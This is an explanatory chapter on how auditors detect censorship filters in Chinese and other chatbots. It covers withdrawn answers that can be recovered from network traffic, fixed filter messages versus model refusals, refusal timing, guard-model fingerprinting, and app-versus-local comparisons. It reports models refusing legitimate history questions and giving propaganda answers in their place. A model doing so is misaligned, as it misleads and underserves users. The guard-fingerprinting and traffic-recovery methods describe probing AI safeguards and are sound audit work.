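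Baidu-Chat's output blocks are the hardest case. The server sends the complete answer and no error, but the page stops displaying it partway, sometimes after a word or two. In the researchers' example, the user sees one flattering sentence about how Mao's Cultural Revolution changed Chinese society. The traffic contains several more paragraphs, which also cover the seizure of power, ideological education and the move towards a more authoritarian style of rule. Ablove and colleagues rejected the possibility that a slow browser could be cutting the text short, because the answers to particular questions were cut off repeatedly. This is convincing for those questions, but less so for the many whose answers were cut off only once or twice.

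A service may also flag a subject without blocking it. After some answers, Qwen briefly displayed a warning about sensitive content but left the answer on the screen. In the traffic, the warning matched an error in the request that normally fetches suggested follow-up questions. Qwen also attached subject labels, including "Censorship" and "Core Socialist Values", to questions that it answered. Doubao gave each exchange a risk number between 0 and 13, and every blocked exchange had one of four values. A label or risk number shows that the service classifies conversations, but an auditor needs a missing or interrupted answer to conclude that it blocked one.

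### How much each service blocked

The next table counts a version of a question as blocked if the service blocked it in at least one of the five runs.

| Service | English (of 80) | Simplified (of 80) | Traditional (of 80) | All versions (of 240) | Most common kind of block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 | 186 | Output, 79% of blocks |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 | 117 | Output, 53% |
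| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 | 88 | Output, 62% |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 | 62 | Input, 74% |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 | Input, 89% |

The ranking depends partly on this way of counting. DeepSeek looks considerably stricter because it blocked 88 versions at least once and Qwen only 62, but the two blocked almost the same number of attempts. DeepSeek blocked 230 of its 1,200 attempts, or 19%, and Qwen's figures imply about 223. Qwen blocked fewer versions but blocked most of them every time. Someone who asks a single question once is about equally likely to run into a filter on either service.

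Baidu-Chat still ranks first on both counts, with 504 of 1,200 attempts blocked. Almost four fifths of those are output blocks that the researchers inferred from a partly displayed page, so its lead is less certain than the gap suggests. Without those, Baidu-Chat would have 108 blocked attempts, fewer than DeepSeek.

Doubao's answers may be more censored than its 14 blocked versions suggest, because the study counted only blocks by software outside the model. A service needs few such blocks if its model has learned to give the official account. The researchers noticed some refusals by the models themselves, which arrived through the stream as complete answers with no error.

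### Why input blocks repeat and output blocks do not

If the input filter on DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a question once, it blocked it in all five runs. Qwen's filter, for example, blocked 33 question versions five times each, for a total of 165 blocks. In both Chinese scripts, all four input filters blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" and a question about the meaning of "May 35th", a code for 4 June, the date of the killings.

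The blocks depended more on wording than on subject. Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao each blocked the same questions in Simplified and Traditional Chinese, but a largely different set in English. Qwen's input filter stopped two of the three questions about disputed territory when they were in English, although the Chinese versions usually received full answers. Kimi blocked five questions in Simplified Chinese and the same ones in Traditional, except the question about who leads China. Further tests by the researchers indicated that the input filters reacted to combinations of keywords, which would explain why translating a question can change the result.

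Output blocks were much less regular. In 349 cases, a service's output filter blocked a version of a question at least once. This is more than 240 because the count treats each service separately. The filter blocked all five runs in only 29 of these cases, or 32 if you add up the paper's breakdown by service. Either figure is less than a tenth of the total.

The difference is expected if the output filter checks the answer, since a name or phrase that triggers it may appear in one attempt and not in the next. Blocks should then be regular when an answer can hardly avoid the sensitive detail, and they were. DeepSeek withdrew its answer to the question about China's leader in at least four runs out of five in every language, since an answer has to name Xi Jinping. Baidu-Chat blocked the question about sources of tension between China and the United States just as regularly, because its answers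 mentioned the territorial disputes in the South China Sea.

DeepSeek has described an arrangement for R1 in which keywords in the question start the review. The trigger would then be the same in every run, and the variation would come from the reviewing model's verdicts on different answers. The traffic looks the same whether the trigger or the verdict varies, so a recording shows that something on the server withdrew an answer after generation had begun, but not what rule it applied.

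### Text that the user never sees

The later the filter acts, the more of a blocked answer reaches the device. Ablove and colleagues compared the lengths, in tokens, of withdrawn and complete answers. On DeepSeek and Qwen, the withdrawn answers were on average nearly as long as the complete ones, so the browser had received almost everything before the page removed it. The lengths varied more on DeepSeek, which suggests that some answers stopped early. Kimi's withdrawn answers were clearly shorter than the complete ones. Baidu-Chat sent whole answers. The researchers left Doubao out of the comparison because it had so few output blocks.

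For an auditor, this text is more useful than the refusal that replaced it. If a recovered answer names those killed in 1989, the model wrote about them, using whatever the search step gave it, and another layer removed the account. If the recovered text is already evasive, the filter was not the only layer censoring the answer. Auditors should therefore code the recovered text in the same way as the visible answers.

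When a service blocks a question after the search, the recording still contains the sources, so the auditor can examine the search step separately. On average, Kimi returned 27 links per question, Baidu-Chat 23.6, DeepSeek 18, Doubao 6 and Qwen 5.2. Baidu's own pages made up 45% of Baidu-Chat's links, and Toutiao, ByteDance's news platform, made up 22% of Doubao's.

The search step did retrieve foreign sources, though. China's national firewall blocks seven of the 33 most common domains, including Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and China Digital Times. DeepSeek withdrew 27 of the 33 answers for which it had retrieved a Wikipedia page, whereas Qwen withdrew only 34 of 373. The Wikipedia pages may not have caused the withdrawals, because DeepSeek seldom searched and may have done so mainly for questions that were likely to produce a sensitive answer anyway.

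The same caution applies to comparing Kimi's answer rates with and without a search. Excluding input blocks, Kimi answered 67% of the time when it searched and 91% of the time when it didn't. Kimi decided when to search, so the two groups contain different questions. To measure the effect of searching, an auditor would have to send the same questions in both conditions.

Baidu-Chat's abandoned searches are easier to interpret. In about a tenth of attempts, it announced its search terms and then sent no results. Of those attempts, 28.6% ended immediately, 69.2% ended in an output block and 2.2% produced an ordinary answer. When the search went ahead, Baidu-Chat answered 65% of the time. An abandoned search was therefore almost always part of a block, although the first visible sign of the block could be a half-displayed answer.

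### Other places and later dates

A service might show users in China a different version than users abroad. Ablove and colleagues ran their main test from the United States, after trying the services on public Wi-Fi networks in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan between 19 and 24 February 2025. In all three places, DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao each blocked the same questions at the input stage, and Baidu-Chat blocked the same 14 questions before the search results. None of the tests took place in mainland China, where the filters could be stricter.

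When a test is run matters more than where. All five services changed after January 2025, and Ablove and colleagues gave examples in their presentation. Baidu-Chat began to offer DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, so someone who repeats the test there may now be measuring Baidu's filters around another company's model. Alibaba had offered Qwen only through a console for business customers before opening it to the public. The researchers also warned that services might stop sending the hidden text to the browser. They published the server's raw responses and the matching screen text, so anyone can check their classification even though nobody can rerun the services as they were in March 2025.

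Retractions were still happening twenty months later. According to *The answers that disappear* (2026), the online publication AIthropology Lab put six questions about feminism in China to nine models, four of them Chinese, on the night of 17 November 2026. It asked the questions in Spanish and in Chinese. One question asked DeepSeek, in Spanish, whether Weibo and other Chinese platforms delete feminist posts or accounts. DeepSeek's interface displays the model's reasoning while it works, and the testers saved the text a few seconds after sending the question.

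By then DeepSeek had described the subject as sensitive and in need of balanced information. It had found 29 search results, opened five pages and started to summarise them. The summary mentioned that China's internet regulator targets the promotion of "extreme feminism" in its clean-up campaigns. AIthropology Lab confirmed that the regulator had listed it in a campaign of January 2025. When the testers looked at the screen again, the message "Sorry, that is beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else." had replaced the reasoning, sources and summary.

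The question had clearly passed the input filter, because the service had searched the web and begun to write. An output filter is the most likely cause of what followed, but what appeared on the screen isn't proof. If the model had reasoned at length and then refused in one short line, and the page had hidden the reasoning at that moment, the refusal would also have looked like a retraction. The wording makes this less likely, because Ablove and colleagues had shown nearly the same sentence among the block notices of March 2025. A recording of the traffic would have settled the matter by showing whether the stream ended with a content-filter error or with an ordinary "stop".

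The test was also very small, with two disappearances reported from a single night. If each model got each question once in each language, that is two out of 108 answers, or two out of 48 counting only the Chinese models. This is too little data to estimate a rate or to tell whether the same question would have received a full answer the next morning. The disappearances do show that DeepSeek was still displaying text before it had finished checking it, this time in a language that Ablove and colleagues had not tested.

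### When nothing disappears

A retraction that comes with an error citing a content check is strong evidence of an output filter. The recording also contains the text that the page removed, which shows that the server had started to send an answer. A lost connection or an overloaded server could also interrupt an answer, but neither would produce such an error. The auditor still has to check that the error belongs to the answer and not to another request on the page, as with Qwen's warnings about follow-up questions.

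The lack of a retraction proves much less. Five attempts can easily miss a filter that withdraws only some answers, and if the model itself refuses, the filter has nothing to withdraw. A provider that wants to keep deleted answers out of researchers' recordings can also hold the text on the server until the filter has approved it. The user would then see a complete answer after a pause or a fixed refusal message, and the traffic would contain no hidden text.

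A held-back answer is easy to mistake for an input block, since the refusal arrives first in both cases. Repeating the question helps tell them apart, because a filter that checks a differently worded answer each time will probably let some through. This doesn't work for questions like the one about China's leader, where every answer contains the same name.

The time before the refusal is a second clue. A keyword check takes a fraction of a second, but a 400-token answer takes eight seconds to write at 50 tokens per second. An auditor can alternate the Tiananmen question with the San Francisco control question, sending each 20 times. If the refusals always arrive within half a second, the service can't have generated a full answer first. If they take about as long as the complete control answer, the service has probably written something and discarded it. A long wait is weaker evidence than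 a short one, because a busy server, a slow classifier, or a model that reasons before refusing can cause the same delay.

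## Telling a filter's fixed message from the model's own refusal

An auditor who can't record traffic, perhaps because a phone app won't connect through a recording program, can still compare the refusals on the screen. A filter sends prewritten text, while a model composes its refusal token by token. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) used this difference to sort refusals from 14 models. Of the 156,486 answers to requests of the form "Tell me about" a political figure, in the six official languages of the United Nations, about 3.3% were refusals.

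The researchers labeled a refusal "error" when the API returned a moderation error, "canned" when exactly the same text appeared at least n times, and "generated" otherwise. They assumed that errors and canned refusals come from software outside the model and that generated refusals come from the model's training.

### Grouping the refusals

To run this test in an app, the auditor copies every refusal in full and groups those that match character for character. The auditor then changes one feature of the request at a time, for example by rephrasing the question, translating it, or asking for a table or an answer in the style of a schoolteacher. A fixed message should stay the same, except that the page may translate it to match the user's language setting. A model's refusal is more likely to adapt, for instance by apologising in the language of the question.

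The content of a refusal can be as useful a clue as whether its wording repeats. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) found that some model refusals were very short and unexplained, while others cited legal, policy or safety reasons. If a refusal names the politician in the question and explains what is wrong with the request, a model probably wrote it. A bare "I can't answer that" could come from a model or a filter.

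### Models also repeat themselves

Identical wording is weaker evidence of a filter than it seems, because models may also repeat their own refusals word for word. In the traffic from March 2025, Ablove and colleagues found 57 short refusals that arrived as complete answers, without any sign of a block. They attribute these to the models themselves, although there are only five different texts among them.

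| Service | What the model wrote | Times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question", then a description of itself as a helpful and harmless assistant | 36 |
| Doubao | "I can't provide you with relevant help", then an offer to discuss something else | 9 |
| Kimi | "I can't answer this question" (in Chinese) | 8 |
| Doubao | "I can't answer this question", then an invitation to ask others | 2 |
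| Qwen | "Sorry, I am unable to assist with this request" (in Chinese) | 2 |

DeepSeek gave its refusal in response to a question about the Great Leap Forward, the 1958 to 1962 campaign that led to a famine. Each version of a question ran only five times, so the 36 copies must come from at least eight versions. So the same text came back for different questions as well as for repeats of one question.

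A model can repeat a refusal word for word without a filter, but only if its training has made that wording overwhelmingly likely or its temperature is set low. DeepSeek's refusal is about 23 tokens long. Suppose that, once the model has written the first token, each of the other 22 has a probability of 0.999. All 36 refusals would then match with probability 0.999^(22 × 36), or about 45%. At 0.99 per token, the chance falls to about 0.03%.

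These refusals appeared irregularly, whereas the input filters on these four services blocked a question every time or never. No affected question drew a refusal every time, and the average was about three runs out of five. Ablove and colleagues noticed the refusals because they were much shorter than ordinary answers, so the study may have missed longer ones with more varied wording. Their data show that a model's short refusals can repeat exactly, but not how often models refuse in other ways.

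The rule used by Noels and colleagues would label DeepSeek's 36 refusals as canned for any threshold n up to 36. In their data, an older DeepSeek model refused a question about Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, in almost the same words as those refusals. They do not list DeepSeek among the models with canned refusals, so the text may have varied more or appeared too rarely to reach the threshold. A small audit can also miss a stock refusal. A model that gives the same refusal to one question in 500 will produce about five copies in 2,371 questions, the number of people in their list, but probably none in a test of 100. Noels and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold may not clearly separate canned refusals from generated ones.

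Their "generated" category has the opposite problem, because it can include answers that are not refusals. When asked about Michael Collins, Gemini replied that two well-known people have that name, an Irish revolutionary and an American astronaut. The judging model marked this as a refusal.

A filter's message can also look like the model's own refusal. Doubao's output filter ends an interrupted answer with a sentence meaning "Sorry, I can't answer your question", so it looks as if the model itself stopped and refused. The sentence closely resembles one of the refusals that Doubao's model generates. The visible difference is a pop-up suggesting another subject, so an auditor should save a full screenshot as well as the text.

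### Calibrating with DeepSeek's two messages

An auditor can learn what each message means by recording the traffic for a few instances of it. This is necessary with DeepSeek, for example, because its service has two standard ways of turning down a question.

| | Scope message | Apology |
|---|---|---|
| On the screen | The subject is "beyond my current scope" | "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question" |
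| In the traffic | An error that names the content filter | A complete answer with no error |
| In 1,200 attempts | 230 blocked attempts | 36 model refusals |
| Across five runs | Always the same for input blocks, irregular for output blocks | Irregular |
| Source | Software outside the model | The model |

Sorting by repetition alone would attribute all 266 cases to a filter. This would overstate filter blocks only slightly, at 22% of attempts instead of 19%, but it would miss all 36 model refusals. The traffic can't show whether those refusals came from training or from a system prompt.

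Once the auditor has matched each message to a code, screenshots from other users become much more useful. Even if ten out of ten recordings of the scope message contain the filter's error, the error could still be missing in up to 26% of cases, at the 95% confidence level, so a key based on two or three recordings is only a rough guide. The key can also go out of date, since a provider can rewrite a message at any time or train its model to use the same words.

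### How long a refusal takes

If a refusal appears within a second, the service did not write and discard a long answer first, but the model may still have written a short refusal. At 50 tokens per second, DeepSeek's 23-token apology takes about half a second to write. A question with an equally short answer, such as "What is the capital of Peru?", is therefore a better control than the San Francisco question. If the refusals consistently arrive before the first word of such answers, the model probably did not write them. If the two kinds of reply take equally long, the chance that all five refusals in a test would be faster than all five controls is 1 in 252.

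A stored model refusal can come back as quickly as a filter's notice, and a busy server can delay either, so the auditor should vary and alternate the requests as before. Searching also adds time, and services differ in how often they do it. Once a question had passed the input filter, Qwen completed a search in 98% of attempts and DeepSeek in only 15%. If the control question triggers a search and the sensitive one doesn't, the refusal will look suspiciously fast even if the model wrote it. The auditor should turn search off for both questions where the app allows it.

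Stopwatch timings also include any delay from the page, which may display text at a fixed pace after the server has sent it. Models that reason before answering sometimes skip that step on sensitive subjects, so they refuse faster than they answer. Timing is best used to support other evidence, and a clear gap in one direction is more informative than a small difference in averages.

### ChatGPT's blocked names

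Around the start of December 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-reply whenever it had to write the name "David Mayer". In *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*, the programmer Simon Willison listed six such names and noted that several belonged to people who had complained that ChatGPT defamed them. These blocks concerned legal risk rather than politics, but they are unusually easy to locate.

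According to 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer*, ChatGPT responded to each of three names with the same message, "I'm unable to produce a response", and then ended the chat. This happened even mid-conversation and however users worded the request. A fixed message alone proves little, for the reasons given above, but Willison reported that OpenAI's API was unaffected, which makes training an unlikely cause. A system prompt in the app could explain the difference from the API, but it could hardly make the model end a chat with an error.

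In a discussion thread, *Why does ChatGPT throw an error when outputting David Mayer*, a user asked about Akhmed Chatayev, a militant linked to the alias "David Mayer". ChatGPT used his real name repeatedly, but when the user asked for his aliases, it began to answer and then stopped with an error. The blocked name was not in the question, so the trigger was most likely in the output. An Ars Technica report archived by the AI Incident Database also describes a hard-coded filter that stops the model's output before it reaches the user.

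The speed of the change is further evidence of a filter. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that "David Mayer" worked again by the following Tuesday while the other names remained blocked. OpenAI did not answer the newspaper's questions. Removing one name from a list is a small edit, whereas retraining the model to write that name and still break off at the others would be a strange fix. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* also describes the blocks as hard-coded, and its writer got an error when trying to generate text about Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had complained about false claims.

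### Gemini's safety settings

Google lets programmers change most of Gemini's safety filters through the API. Noels and colleagues had data from Gemini with these filters off and reran all the requests with the default settings, which they took to resemble what ordinary users get. Errors became far more frequent. Refusal rates were highest for people born in the United States and other developed countries.

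The errors are good evidence of a filter because the API reports a safety block instead of returning an answer. The size of the increase is less certain because the model changed along with the filter settings. The data with the filters off came from an experimental Gemini model, and the later data came from Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Noels and colleagues tested the API's settings, not the app, so their result does not explain the standard reply that the Gemini app has given to questions about elections. A fixed reply like this could come from a filter, a system prompt or training. To tell which, an auditor would have to record the app's traffic or compare its reply with the API's.

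### Alice's overwritten answer

In the opinion article *I tested Russia's AI*, Ihor Samokhodskyi describes asking six chatbots seven questions about the war in Ukraine in English, Ukrainian and Russian. One was Alice, the assistant of the Russian company Yandex. Asked about Bucha, a town near Kyiv where Russian forces killed civilians in 2022, Alice correctly answered in English that Russian forces were responsible. A screen recording shows a refusal replacing the answer seconds later. Like DeepSeek's retractions, this points to an output filter and code in the app. The European Leadership Network's *The AI lens of cognitive warfare* says Alice overwrote the answer before users saw it, but that is hard to reconcile with the recording, which shows the text.

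Smus's undated blog post *Large and sometimes Oppressive Language Models (LOLs)* also describes answers from DeepSeek and YandexGPT, Yandex's language model, that begin and then abruptly stop. He concludes that a separate model must be interrupting them. The interruptions suggest separate software, but a simple word list would have the same effect.

Samokhodskyi claims in the title that Alice has "been trained to lie", which goes further than the video. According to Respublica, a Lithuanian news site, two evaluators scored 126 answers, one for each combination of question, language and chatbot. Alice refused six of the seven questions in English and none in Russian, where six of its answers endorsed Kremlin claims. If language made no difference, there would be only a 0.2% chance that all six refusals fell among the English answers. The language effect is probably real, but the Russian answers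 could come from training, a system prompt or the sources that Alice's search returned. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *Russia's war in Ukraine* that, when asked in Ukrainian, Alice mostly either refused or repeated pro-Kremlin narratives.

The audit by Noels and colleagues found nearly the reverse for YandexGPT, which refused especially often in Russian. Some of its refusals looked canned. Asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, it replied that many websites had information on the subject and linked to Yandex's search page. Refusing was a deliberate policy at the time. The Moscow Times (2024) quoted Alexander Kraynov, Yandex's head of AI development, as saying that bad answers would probably have led to a ban and that avoiding the question was "the best thing we can do for now".

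The two tests may have had different results because Yandex has since replaced refusals in Russian with the official line, as that critic would have preferred, or only because one test used an API model and biographical questions while the other used the app and questions about the war. Kraynov's remark is evidence of intent, but a company can carry out such a policy in any layer.

### Identifying the guard model

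When the evidence points to a filter, an auditor may want to know which one. Some companies use a guard model, a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe, and several guard models are free to download. In *Peering Behind the Shield*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether an outsider can recognise one of these from a chatbot's refusals.

Their method relies on each guard model's particular mistakes. They used an algorithm to create texts that one guard labels as unsafe although other guards and ordinary models should find them harmless. If a chatbot refuses these texts about as often as the guard does, it is probably running that guard or a modified version of it. For a guard that refuses a share r₀ of the texts and a chatbot that refuses a share r, the match score is

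(min(r, r₀) / r₀)².

Yang and colleagues conclude that the guard is present if the score is above 0.5, which requires the chatbot to refuse at least 71% as often as the guard does. For example, if the guard refuses 90% of the texts, the test is positive when the chatbot refuses 70% (a score of 0.60) and negative when it refuses 60% (a score of 0.44).

The researchers tried this on chatbots they had built from two models, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o. For each model, they made one version without a guard and ten with different guards. They tested each chatbot for four candidate guards, WildGuard and three generations of Meta's LlamaGuard. When the guard checked the user's question, the test was right for every candidate and every chatbot.

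Commercial services are harder to test, because the auditor doesn't know whether the filter is on the list of candidates. Yang and colleagues chose guards that anyone can download, because many developers build on them. The method doesn't identify keyword lists or a company's private classifier. For DeepSeek, which reviews R1's answers with its own model, a negative result would rule out only the guards tested. The four candidates also target general safety risks, so finding one behind a Chinese chatbot would not explain why the chatbot refuses to discuss 1989.

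## Comparing the app, the API and the downloaded model

The wording and timing of a refusal can suggest that the model wrote it, but not why. DeepSeek's apology, for instance, could come from training or from an instruction the company places before each question. If the developer has published the weights, an auditor can run them on another computer and ask the same questions. The weights stay the same, so a restriction that disappears must have come from something the original host added, such as a filter, a system prompt or a search step. A restriction that persists on every host probably comes from the weights.

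Differences between the app and the API come from what the provider adds only to the app, and differences between the API and a local run come from what it adds to API requests. Testing the model on a host in another country also helps, because the host has different motives. An American cloud company has no obvious reason to insert Beijing's position on Taiwan into its customers' answers, so if that position appears there too, it very likely comes from the weights.

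### The dispute over DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, both in its app and as downloadable weights. The app's refusals soon attracted attention, and some commentators thought the censorship happened entirely in the company's cloud service, so a private copy would be free of it. A test by Fortune (2025) seemed to support them. R1 withheld answers online, but a version with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) answered questions about Tiananmen and the Uyghurs when run on a laptop.

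Wired and TechCrunch reached the opposite conclusion, according to the TechCrunch article reposted as Kowatek's *No, DeepSeek isn't uncensored if you run it locally*. Wired found censorship in both the application and the training. The reasoning of a locally run copy included a reminder to "avoid mentioning" events like the Cultural Revolution and to focus on the positive side of the Communist Party. TechCrunch used a copy hosted by Groq, an American company that runs other developers' models on its own chips. That copy described the Kent State shootings of 1970, when American soldiers killed students at a protest, but replied "I cannot answer" when asked about Tiananmen. Kent State is a good control question because it also involves soldiers shooting protesters.

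Yet at least one of these tests, and perhaps all three, did not involve R1. Fortune's copy was a distilled model, a much smaller one trained to imitate R1. R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up more than 300 gigabytes even at half a byte each, so no ordinary laptop can run it. The DeepSeek model that Groq announced for its service was also distilled. It was Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, trained further on text that R1 had generated. If TechCrunch used that model, it did not test R1 either.

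### Ten thousand questions that R1 would not answer properly

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *R1dacted*. They wanted questions that R1 won't answer but other models will. An existing public set of 1,156 questions on sensitive Chinese subjects didn't help much. OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83% of them because many asked for something harmful.

The researchers therefore made their own set of questions. They took subjects from China Digital Times' archive of 1,965 articles deleted from the Chinese internet and sorted them into 96 categories. GPT-4o wrote some of the questions, and the rest came from Reddit and Twitter posts. The researchers then removed every question that o3-mini-high, GPT-4o or a small Llama model had flagged as unsafe. Of the remaining questions, they kept the 10,030 English ones that R1 refused or answered with propaganda.

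R1 refused in only 2.7% of these 10,030 cases. In the rest, it gave a stock answer favourable to China, such as declaring that Taiwan has always been Chinese territory. An auditor who counted only refusals would have found about 270 and might have concluded that the downloaded model was almost uncensored. In both kinds of case, R1 also skipped the written reasoning that normally comes before its answers.

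R1 withheld answers to all 10,030 questions because the researchers had chosen questions whose answers it withheld. To get a fairer rate, they had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions for each of the 96 categories. R1 withheld all 30 answers in 66 categories and more than 90% in 86. Its lowest rate was on the Great Leap Forward, where it withheld 20 of 30.

Naseh and colleagues also put the 10,030 questions to other models.

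| Model | Where it ran | Answers withheld |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, the general model that contributed to R1's training | Microsoft's Azure cloud | 1,344 (13.4%) |
| Six models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 | The researchers' own processors | 15 to 30 each (0.15% to 0.30%) |
| QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba | Locally | 13 clear refusals (0.13%) |

V3's result is useful because Microsoft, not DeepSeek, hosted the model. Of V3's 1,344 withheld answers, 1,296 were fluent texts favourable to China that didn't answer the question. A content filter can block an answer but can't write one, and Microsoft had little reason to ask for such answers in a system prompt, so they almost certainly came from V3's weights. The 13.4% figure is not V3's general rate of withholding answers, because the researchers chose the questions based on R1's behaviour, not V3's.

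QwQ-32B showed the opposite pattern. The researchers report that Alibaba's website was much stricter than the local copy, although they give no rate for the website. Most of QwQ's political censorship therefore seems to have come from the service, whereas R1's was in the weights. The count of 13 includes only clear refusals, so QwQ may have given more slanted answers than the table shows.

### Why the distilled models behaved differently

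The distilled models withheld very little, although they had learned from R1. To find out why, Naseh and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples and added a few of R1's withheld answers about Taiwan. With 30 such answers in the training data, the model withheld 191 of 200 answers to other questions about Taiwan. It also became more likely to withhold answers on other sensitive Chinese subjects.

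A few examples can therefore be enough to pass on censorship. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples for its own distillation, but few of them can have been about sensitive Chinese subjects, because the resulting models withheld so little. The researchers think some may have been included, because most of the remaining cases of censorship were about Tiananmen.

This helps to reconcile the three press tests. Tiananmen is the subject on which a distilled model is most likely to refuse, and TechCrunch asked about it. Fortune's model answered the question, but these models refuse so rarely that one answer is weak evidence. When a distilled model did refuse, it typically wrote some reasoning first, whereas R1 skipped the reasoning. Wired's copy reasoned about what to avoid, so it may also have been a distilled model.

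The crawler described earlier found many refusals in the distilled Llama model with 70 billion parameters, including on Taiwan and human rights. In *R1dacted*, the same model withheld only 0.15% of answers. The results differ partly because a crawler searches for refusals and lists their topics, and that list can be long even if the model answers nearly everything. The two teams also formatted their requests differently, which may have changed how often the model refused.

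### An API can have its own filter

In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) found evidence that DeepSeek's API did more than pass questions to R1. In February and March 2025, they took 646 subjects from China Digital Times' archive and asked R1 in Chinese to comment on each as a social issue in China. They also asked it about 20 neutral subjects, such as the blocking of the Suez Canal in 2021.

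For four of the 646 subjects, the server returned an error with status code 400 and the message "Content Exists Risk". This is the provider's own record of a content check, so these four are filter blocks. For another eight, the server returned an empty answer, which Qiu and colleagues also counted as censorship. Those eight are less certain, because an overloaded server can also send an empty answer. None of the 20 neutral subjects produced an error or an empty answer, but a sample that small is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

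The code 400 normally means that the server rejected the request. But if the auditor asked for the whole answer at once, the server could have generated it, checked it and only then sent the code. Streaming the answer helps to separate the two cases, because if text arrives before the error, the model has run.

The large gap in block rates between DeepSeek's app and its API suggests that the company filtered the app much more heavily. Ablove and colleagues found that the app blocked 19% of attempts in March 2025, while the API blocked 1.9% of requests, even counting empty answers. But the two studies used different questions, and the app was running V3, not R1. To confirm the difference, an auditor would have to send the same questions to both in the same week, with the same model selected.

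Errors are easy to miss in a large test. A program that sends thousands of requests may skip failed ones or save them as blank answers. A judging model may then mark the blanks as refusals unless the auditor has kept the error codes.

### A comparison with 100 questions

Suppose an auditor puts 100 questions to an app and to a local copy of its model. The app withholds 40 answers and the local copy refuses 25. The gap of 15 suggests that the host adds restrictions, but the auditor also needs to check which questions each one refused.

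If the app uses the same weights and prompt as the local model, and each question always gets the same result, then the 25 questions the local model refuses should all be among the 40 that fail in the app.

| | Local run refuses | Local run answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| App withholds | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| App answers | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The host is therefore blocking the 15 questions in the top row that only the app leaves unanswered. Fifteen is a minimum, because the host may also block some of the other 25, where the model's own refusal would hide the filter.

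The same totals can also come from a very different result.

| | Local run refuses | Local run answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| App withholds | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| App answers | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Now the app answers 15 questions that the local model refuses. A filter can't explain this, because filters only remove answers. The app refuses 40% of the questions, so by chance it would refuse about 10 of the 25 that the local model refuses, which matches the overlap. The app is probably running a different model or prompt, or its search step is adding material that makes the model more willing to answer. The auditor therefore can't subtract the local model's refusals from the app's and conclude that the host added 15 restrictions.

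#### Testing the difference

Since both systems received the same questions, the right test for a difference in their rates is a paired one. McNemar's test ignores the questions on which the two agree. If b questions fail only in the app and c fail only locally, and the two systems are equally strict, each of the b + c disagreements is equally likely to fall on either side. The first table has 15 disagreements, all on the app's side, and the probability of a split that one-sided is

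2 × 0.5¹⁵ ≈ 0.00006.

In the second table, the disagreements are split 30 to 15, and the probability of a split at least that uneven by chance is about 0.04. The difference between the app and the local run is therefore significant at the usual 5% level in both tables. But the test only compares how strict the two are, so it can't show whether the app runs the same model. The number of questions refused only by the local run is a much better guide to that.

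That number can be above zero even with identical weights, because a model may refuse a question in one attempt and answer it in the next. If the model refuses a question with probability r and the host withholds a share f of the answers it does write, the app fails with probability

a = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − f).

If a model refuses 60% of questions (r) and its host removes half of the remaining answers (f), 80% of questions go unanswered (a). An auditor can estimate the share of answers the host removes as f = (a − r) / (1 − r), unless the model always refuses, because the host then has no answers to remove. If f is negative and chance can't explain it, something other than a filter differs between the two systems.

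Running the local copy twice gives a simple estimate of how much the results vary by chance. If each run refuses 25 questions but only 20 are refused in both, then about five questions are refused in the first run and answered in the second by chance alone. At that rate, fewer than one in 4,000 tests should turn up 15 or more questions that the local copy refuses and the app answers.

Asking each question five times on both the app and the downloaded model is better still. If both are equally likely to refuse a question, the probability that the downloaded model refuses all five times and the app answers all five times is at most 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. In a set of 100 questions, one such case could be luck, but two or more would happen by chance less than 0.5% of the time.

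### What can break the comparison

The most common mistake is to test the wrong model, as the dispute over R1 shows. Distilled models often include the original model's name in their own, and programs for running models at home may shorten these names. The easiest way to tell the models apart is to check the number of parameters. The auditor should also note which model a distilled model was built from, since a distilled Llama may keep refusals from Meta's training.

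The app, the API and the downloaded model may be different versions even when they share a name. A provider can connect the same API name to a newer model or change an app's model overnight. When Ablove and colleagues tested Qwen's app, it was running Qwen 2.5-Max, whose weights Alibaba hadn't released, so they couldn't have compared it with a local copy. Auditors should record exactly which files they downloaded and run the app and local tests as close together in time as possible.

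Local software also has to format the conversation with the model's chat template, the fixed pattern used in its training to mark where the user's message ends and the reply begins. With the wrong template, a model may act less like an assistant and more like a text predictor, and refuse less often. Templates matter even more for R1, because it nearly always skips its reasoning when it withholds an answer. Two hosts that handle the reasoning part of the template differently could therefore get different results from identical weights.

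Compression can change the result in the other direction. The refusals in Perplexity's retrained model appeared only in the compressed copy, so an auditor who compresses a model to fit it on a smaller computer may find refusals that the full model doesn't have. Temperature has to match as well. Naseh and colleagues used 0.6 for the distilled models and Qiu and colleagues used 1.3 for R1, both following the developer's recommendations. Users can rarely see an app's temperature, which is another reason to repeat every question.

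A web search changes the text that the model receives, so search should be off for both the app and the local model. If the app always searches, the auditor can save the sources it found and put them in the local model's prompt. This only approximates the app's prompt, because the app may select and shorten the sources in ways that users can't see.

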